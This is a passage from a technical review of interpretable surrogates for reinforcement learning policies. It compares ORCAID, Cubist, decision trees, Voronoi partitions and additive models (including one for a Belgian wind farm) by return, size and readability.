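| Voronoi State Partitioning | environment, queries | cells around codewords | linear formula | continuous | Mountain Car, 2 features | none |
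| Critic-driven Voronoi | recordings, critic | cells around codewords | linear formula | continuous | BipedalWalker, 24 features | none |
| Support vector partitioning | recordings, critic | chain of straight cuts | linear formula | continuous | LunarLander, 8 features | none |
| ORCAID | environment, queries | tree of straight cuts | linear formula | continuous | HalfCheetah, 17 features | none |
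| Decision trees | recordings; for VIPER also environment, queries and Q-values | boxes | fixed action | both | drone team, 50 features | 19 practitioners rated tree programs |
| Linear model trees | recorded actions or Q-values | boxes | linear formula | both | docking ship, 9 features; Flappy Bird from pixels | none |
| SILVER and ReShap | recordings, queries | straight cuts or boxes | fixed action | discrete | Atari games, 16 computed features | 30 and 50 people traced a tree |
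| SSX | queries, simulator | groups linked by likely paths | states to head for | discrete | Pac-Man | 32 people told two teachers apart |
| CAPS | recordings, V | boxes | description, action frequencies | discrete | small control and grid tasks | online workers found states on a graph |
| Exact regions of a network | weights | straight cuts | exact formula | both | Cheetah run, 17 features | none |

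Nobody has yet tested whether people can work with a set of linear formulas, one for each region. The user studies listed in the last column all concern methods that use fixed actions, pictures or verbal labels.

The returns are also hard to compare. None of the three papers on Voronoi and support vector partitioning includes a decision tree or a linear model tree as a baseline, so any comparison with trees involves different teachers and different data. On the continuous version of LunarLander, the 32-leaf tree of Ringer and Tokic averages 206 points, while the ten formulas of Deproost and colleagues average 166. But the tree's teacher scored about 263 and the formulas' teacher only 162, so the tree achieved 78% of its teacher's return and the formulas achieved 103%. The ranking therefore depends on which measure is used, and neither measure separates the quality of the method from that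 of the teacher.

### Four surrogates for the same teachers

In July 2026, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues published the closest thing to a fair comparison, testing four kinds of surrogate on nine tasks with continuous actions. Their own method, ORCAID, builds a tree of straight cuts with a linear formula in each leaf. To find a cut, it first compresses the features to the few directions in which the states vary most. It then picks a few random states and computes the cut that passes through all of them (with two compressed features, this is the line through two states). It repeats this many times, fits formulas on both sides of each cut and keeps the cut with the smallest error. If that error is still too large, an evolutionary search adjusts the cut. Finally, ORCAID deletes weights that hardly matter and merges neighbouring leaves that a single formula fits almost as well.

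The three rivals were an ordinary decision tree, Cubist and RuleFit. Cubist writes rules with one-feature conditions and a linear formula for each rule, which makes it a close relative of linear model trees. RuleFit has a single linear formula for the whole state space, but adds yes-or-no features such as "height below 0.3 and falling". All four learned with DAgger, so the decision tree is in effect VIPER without the critic's weights. The researchers trained three teachers per task, distilled each three times and ran every surrogate for 1,000 episodes. These are six of the nine tasks, with the share of the teacher's return and, in brackets, the size of the surrogate as the researchers count it:

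| Task | ORCAID | Cubist | Decision tree | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 98% (24) | 97% (49) | 99% (185) | 82% (61) |
| LunarLander | 90% (316) | 88% (1,161) | 39% (4,099) | 79% (137) |
| Inverted double pendulum | 103% (146) | 69% (1,595) | 5% (4,147) | 7% (94) |
| Swimmer | 90% (62) | 101% (2,761) | 95% (2,384) | 87% (109) |
| Hopper | 89% (720) | 86% (850) | 17% (4,238) | 85% (287) |
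| HalfCheetah | 78% (3,215) | 85% (7,500) | 47% (6,032) | 46% (721) |

Linear formulas helped most on tasks that require delicate balance, such as the double pendulum and Hopper. ORCAID and Cubist both use them and achieve mostly similar returns, but ORCAID needs fewer regions. Its tilted cuts therefore seem to reduce the number of regions more than they improve control.

The table probably understates how well a decision tree can do. On LunarLander, all four surrogates started from the same 5,000 points, scattered around 30 cluster centres. That may be plenty of data for fitting a few formulas but not much for a tree, which needs a separate leaf for every level of thrust. The tree's error on new data was almost twice its error on the training data, a sign of overfitting. With a different teacher and different data, Ringer and Tokic's unpruned tree kept 90% of its teacher's return on the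 same task.

The reported sizes also exaggerate how much larger the tree is than ORCAID's surrogate. The published sizes of small trees fit a rule that counts each leaf as its depth plus the number of features in the state. A Mountain Car tree with one test and two leaves therefore has size 2 × (1 + 2) = 6, although printing it takes only one feature, one threshold and two actions. By the same rule, a size of 4,099 on LunarLander implies about 190 to 256 leaves, depending on their depth. Printing such a tree would take about 740 to 1,020 numbers, which is two to three times the size of ORCAID's surrogate rather than 13 times.

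ORCAID's return on LunarLander rises quickly with size and then levels off:

| Depth of the tree | Size | Share of the teacher's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 38% |
| 2 | 63 | 49% |
| 3 | 141 | 72% |
| 4 | 316 | 90% |
| 5 | 625 | 92% |

A curve like this is more useful than a single result because readers can decide how much return to give up for a shorter explanation. It also allows comparisons at similar sizes. ORCAID keeps 72% of the return at size 141, and RuleFit keeps 79% at size 137. The difference is within the error of the two averages, so on this task one global formula with a few extra conditions does about as well as a small set of regions.

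Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also tested whether a surrogate can help improve its teacher. They mirrored a region (for example, by swapping left and right) and used the region's formula in place of the teacher in the mirrored region. If the return rises, the teacher has failed to learn a symmetry of the task. On LunarLander, mirrored regions from ORCAID raised the return by up to 8.2%, and mirrored paths from decision trees by up to 4.9%. These are the best results of many attempts, so typical gains must be smaller. Still, a higher return is stronger evidence than a claim that the regions look sensible.

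The comparison left out the two Voronoi methods and support vector partitioning. Two of these three methods require the critic, so the comparison can't show whether using it produces a better partition than ORCAID builds from queries alone.

### A diagonal and a square

Two small examples show why no border shape is best for every problem. In the first, the features x and y both run from 0 to 1, and the teacher takes one action where x is greater than y and another elsewhere.

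One straight cut, x − y = 0, reproduces this border exactly. The tree programs of Kohler and colleagues can make this cut because their tests can compare two features. Two codewords, such as (0.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 0.25), also reproduce the border, since every state on the diagonal is equally far from both. A tree that tests one feature at a time can only approximate it with the staircase described in the section on decision trees. This takes 50 leaves for an error of 1% of the area, and twice as many to halve the error.

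These two codewords work only with ordinary straight-line distance. With Manhattan distance, which Deproost and colleagues used in 2025, the state (0.1, 0.2) is 0.7 from both of them. Every other state near that corner is also equally far from both, and the same happens in the opposite corner. Across an eighth of the square, the choice of formula would therefore depend on how ties are broken. Moving the codewords to the corners (0, 1) and (1, 0) solves the problem, but an algorithm that picks codewords from the teacher's path would put them there only by coincidence.

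The second example is the square pit in SimpleGoal, between 0.4 and 0.6 on both axes. A tree isolates it with four tests, which check whether x or y is below 0.4 or above 0.6. A state that fails all four is in the pit. A Voronoi partition needs five codewords, one at the centre of the pit and four placed 0.2 to the left, to the right, above and below. The pit's borders then lie halfway between the central codeword and the other four, at 0.4 and 0.6 on each axis.

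Both solutions also divide the area outside the pit, where one region might have been enough. The tree makes a strip on either side and a block above and below, while the codewords make four wedges that meet along the diagonals. Each threshold in the tree can move without affecting the others, but moving a codeword can change both the edge of the pit and the way the area outside is divided. If the left codeword moves from 0.3 to 0.2 to suit the states around it, the left edge of the pit moves from 0.4 to 0.35.

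The comparison also depends on the number of features. Suppose the state has 24 features and the pit still depends on only two. The tree's four tests take eight numbers, a feature and a threshold for each. The five codewords take 5 × 24 = 120 numbers, because each must give a value for every feature, including the 22 that don't matter. A general straight cut similarly takes 24 weights and an offset, unless the algorithm removes the unnecessary weights, as ORCAID does.

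Which region shape fits best depends on the borders between actions in the policy. *Low-Complexity Policy Tessellations in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (Pokou, 2026) examines these borders in problems small enough to solve exactly. In the inventory problems, a business with 33 possible stock levels and 25 levels of demand chooses among five order sizes. A rule with one linear score per order size, using 15 numbers in all, picked the optimal order in 95.9% of the states. A nearest-neighbour rule reached 99.0%, but it stored 6,400 samples for 825 states, so it came close to memorising the answers. In the queueing problems, where the only decision is whether to admit a new arrival, a single straight boundary defined by three numbers gave the optimal decision in 98.5% of the states.

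These results are encouraging for straight cuts, but they concern optimal policies for orderly problems. A trained network's borders may be more irregular, including some that make no difference to the return. Pokou found that the surrogates' errors were concentrated near the borders, where two actions are worth almost the same. Giving those states extra weight in training reduced a neural classifier's errors from 1.2% to 0.8% of the states without reducing the estimated loss in value. VIPER instead gives more weight to states where a wrong action greatly reduces the return. An analyst who wants accurate borders should therefore weight the data differently from one who wants a good controller.

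### How much there is to read

A linear sub-policy for n features and k action components has k(n + 1) numbers. A codeword has n, a straight cut has n + 1 and a one-feature test has two. From this we can work out the length of a whole surrogate and also how much of it a reader needs in order to trace one decision:

| Surrogate | Whole surrogate | One decision |
|---|---|---|
| Critic-driven Voronoi, LunarLander, 56 regions | 56 × (8 + 18) = 1,456 | 56 × 8 + 18 = 466 |
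| Critic-driven Voronoi, BipedalWalker, 117 regions | 117 × (24 + 100) = 14,508 | 117 × 24 + 100 = 2,908 |
| Support vector, LunarLander, 10 regions | 10 × 18 + 9 × 9 = 261 | at most 9 × 9 + 18 = 99 |
| Pruned decision tree, LunarLander, 32 leaves | 31 × 2 + 32 × 2 = 126 | 5 × 2 + 2 = 12 if balanced |
| Decision tree for one drone, 1,801 leaves | 1,800 × 2 + 1,801 = 5,401 | at most 15 × 2 + 1 = 31 |

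The two columns rank the surrogates differently. The drone's tree is almost four times as long as the Voronoi surrogate for LunarLander, but tracing one of its decisions takes a fifteenth as many numbers. Any codeword in a Voronoi partition might be the nearest, so a reader has to check them all or trust a computer to do it. On BipedalWalker, that means checking almost 3,000 numbers for a single step of the robot.

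The support vector surrogate uses fewer numbers than the Voronoi one mostly because it has ten formulas instead of 56. Cuts and codewords are about the same size, with nine numbers for each cut and eight for each codeword.

The pruned tree is the shortest of the three LunarLander surrogates even though its leaves hold fixed actions, which goes against the argument that linear formulas make surrogates more compact. But the pruned tree had a different teacher, and the ten formulas may copy their teacher's gradual changes of thrust much better than 32 fixed settings could.

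If a tree is too long to read, an analyst can still list the features it uses. Farooq and Iqbal report that 18% of the tests in their drone trees concern the distance to the nearest target, 12% the number of drones in contact and 9% the distance to the edge of the grid. This list is short, but it doesn't show which action each feature favours. It also gives a test that affects three recorded states the same weight as the test at the top, which affects all of them.

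Short surrogates can be unreadable too, like a formula of only nine numbers that Qian and colleagues fitted to the nameless features of *MsPacman*.

### Measuring readability without readers

User studies are expensive, and researchers disagree on what "interpretable" means, so several groups have looked for ways to measure interpretability by computer. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, a 2025 paper also led by Hector Kohler, starts from simulatability, which is how easily a person can work out the policy's action in a given state. In place of human effort, it measures the time a computer needs to calculate one action and the size of the policy in bytes.

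Running time alone would be misleading because numerical software multiplies whole matrices at once, so a small network can run about as fast as a linear formula. The researchers therefore "unfold" each policy into a plain program that carries out every operation separately, which brings the measurement closer to the work a person would have to do. For LunarLander with continuous actions, a linear policy then needs 16 multiplications, while a network with two hidden layers of 16 units needs 8 × 16 + 16 × 16 + 16 × 2 = 416.

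Kohler's group applied these measures to about 40,000 distilled policies. Their conclusions were similar to those of earlier user studies, which supports using the measures, at least for telling broad classes of policy apart. More interpretable policies did not always have lower returns, and some had higher ones. No class had the best balance of readability and return on every task. For example, small networks did well on LunarLander, and trees did well on Pong. *ReShap* reported a similar result in 2026 on fewer tasks, with neither trees nor logistic regression performing best on all of them.

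The two measures roughly match the two columns of the table above, since bytes grow with the size of the whole surrogate and running time grows with the work needed for one decision. A Voronoi surrogate would score badly on running time because it has to compute many distances. Neither measure reflects what the features mean. Renaming "vertical speed" to "feature 15" would make the policy much harder to understand without changing the running time.

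Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tried a different substitute and asked six language models to judge the surrogates. The models rated each one from 1 to 5 on 15 questions, without seeing the returns. On Mountain Car, ORCAID averaged 4.3 and the decision tree 2.1. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, the trees scored slightly higher than ORCAID, and the final verdicts were split evenly. Those two trees kept only 17% and 47% of their teachers' returns, so at least one of them describes a policy that barely moves the robot. The models mostly praised ORCAID for having few regions and parameters, which the researchers had already counted, so the scores add little to those counts until someone compares them with human performance.

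### One additive model for a wind farm

All these comparisons assume that the state space needs dividing. A study of wind power control by Bruninx and colleagues, published in November 2026, suggests that this is not always so. They distilled a policy into a single additive model, which calculates the action as

b + Σᵢ fᵢ(sᵢ) + Σᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ(sᵢ, sⱼ)

Each fᵢ is a curve of any shape for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a function of two features that a reader can view as a heat map. One curve is enough for the teacher |s| from the first section, whereas linear formulas need two regions.

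The controller is for Norther, a 370-megawatt wind farm off the Belgian coast. A wind farm sells its power in advance and pays for deviations from its schedule, but it earns money if a deviation helps balance the grid. For example, when the grid has too much power, the price can become negative, and the farm then earns money by producing less than planned. The grid operator settles the account every 15 minutes, and nobody knows the final price until then. The state has five features: the latest price estimate, a forecast of the grid's imbalance, the farm's accumulated deviation in the current period, the error in its own power forecast, and the minute. The action is how far to move the farm's output from its schedule.

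The teacher was a network trained with SAC in a simulator built on real data from 2022 and 2023. The researchers used the first 18 months for training and the last six for evaluation. They compared additive models with two small decision trees and with a price threshold, the rule that industry often uses. The costs are in euros per megawatt of capacity for each 15-minute period, and the match is R², the share of the variation in the teacher's actions that the surrogate reproduces:

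| Controller | Match with the teacher | Mean cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | – | 3.22 | – |
| Price threshold | – | 1.47 | 54% |
| Decision tree, 2 tests deep | 0.38 | 1.21 | 62% |
| Decision tree, 3 tests deep | 0.45 | 0.75 | 77% |
| Additive model, all 15 terms | 0.61 | 0.36 | 89% |
| Additive model, 7 terms chosen with experts | 0.57 | 0.63 | 80% |
| The same, weighted by profit | 0.57 | 0.58 | 82% |
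| Teacher | – | 0.21 | 93% |

Every additive model beat both trees, but the comparison was uneven. A tree three tests deep has only eight possible outputs and 22 numbers, whereas the seven-term model has one curve and six heat maps. A larger tree, or one with linear leaves, might have done as well as the additive models. Soft decision trees did not, and when they used only the most probable leaf, which is what makes them explainable, they matched the teacher less closely than ordinary trees of the same depth.

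The full model has five curves and ten heat maps, which the researchers considered too much to explain to a grid operator. Some of its terms also had no good justification. One term raised the farm's output whenever the accumulated deviation was positive. This makes sense if the farm is carrying out a plan, but if the deviation comes from a bad wind forecast, the term would continue the error regardless of what the grid needed. The researchers replaced it with a term that also accounts for the forecast error. If the state space were divided into regions instead, the same flaw could be spread over dozens of formulas.

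The curves also showed, to the researchers' surprise, that the controller cuts output especially sharply when the estimated price is between −150 and −200 euros per megawatt-hour, more than at even lower prices. They checked the data and found that the final price is more likely to stay negative in this range. They suspect that many competitors react only below that range and then push the price back up.

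The weighted version multiplies each squared error by a weight that rises with how much more profit the teacher made in that period than the price threshold controller. This requires only logged returns and a simple baseline, not a critic, so it would suit an analyst who has only recordings. It lowered the cost by about 8%, from 0.63 to 0.58. The paper doesn't report how much the results vary across repeated training runs, so the gain could be due to chance.

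There is also reason to expect only a small gain, because the weight reflects how profitable a period was rather than how much a wrong action would have cost (the distinction between low value and lost value in the section on critic-driven partitioning). All 15 minutes of a period get the same return, so the weighting can't single out the minute when the decision mattered. The paper mentions the critic's Q-values as an alternative but does not test them.

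An additive model becomes harder to read as features are added, because the number of pairs grows quickly, from ten with five features to 276 with the 24 features of BipedalWalker. With four motors, a full model would have 96 curves and 1,104 heat maps, and someone would have to decide which to keep. An additive model also can't represent an effect that depends on three features at once, such as a braking rule that applies only when the lander is low, tilted and falling fast. Regions can represent such effects, because a path through a tree may combine any number of conditions. The two approaches can be combined, as when Yasui and colleagues fitted separate additive models to the phases of a robot's stride.
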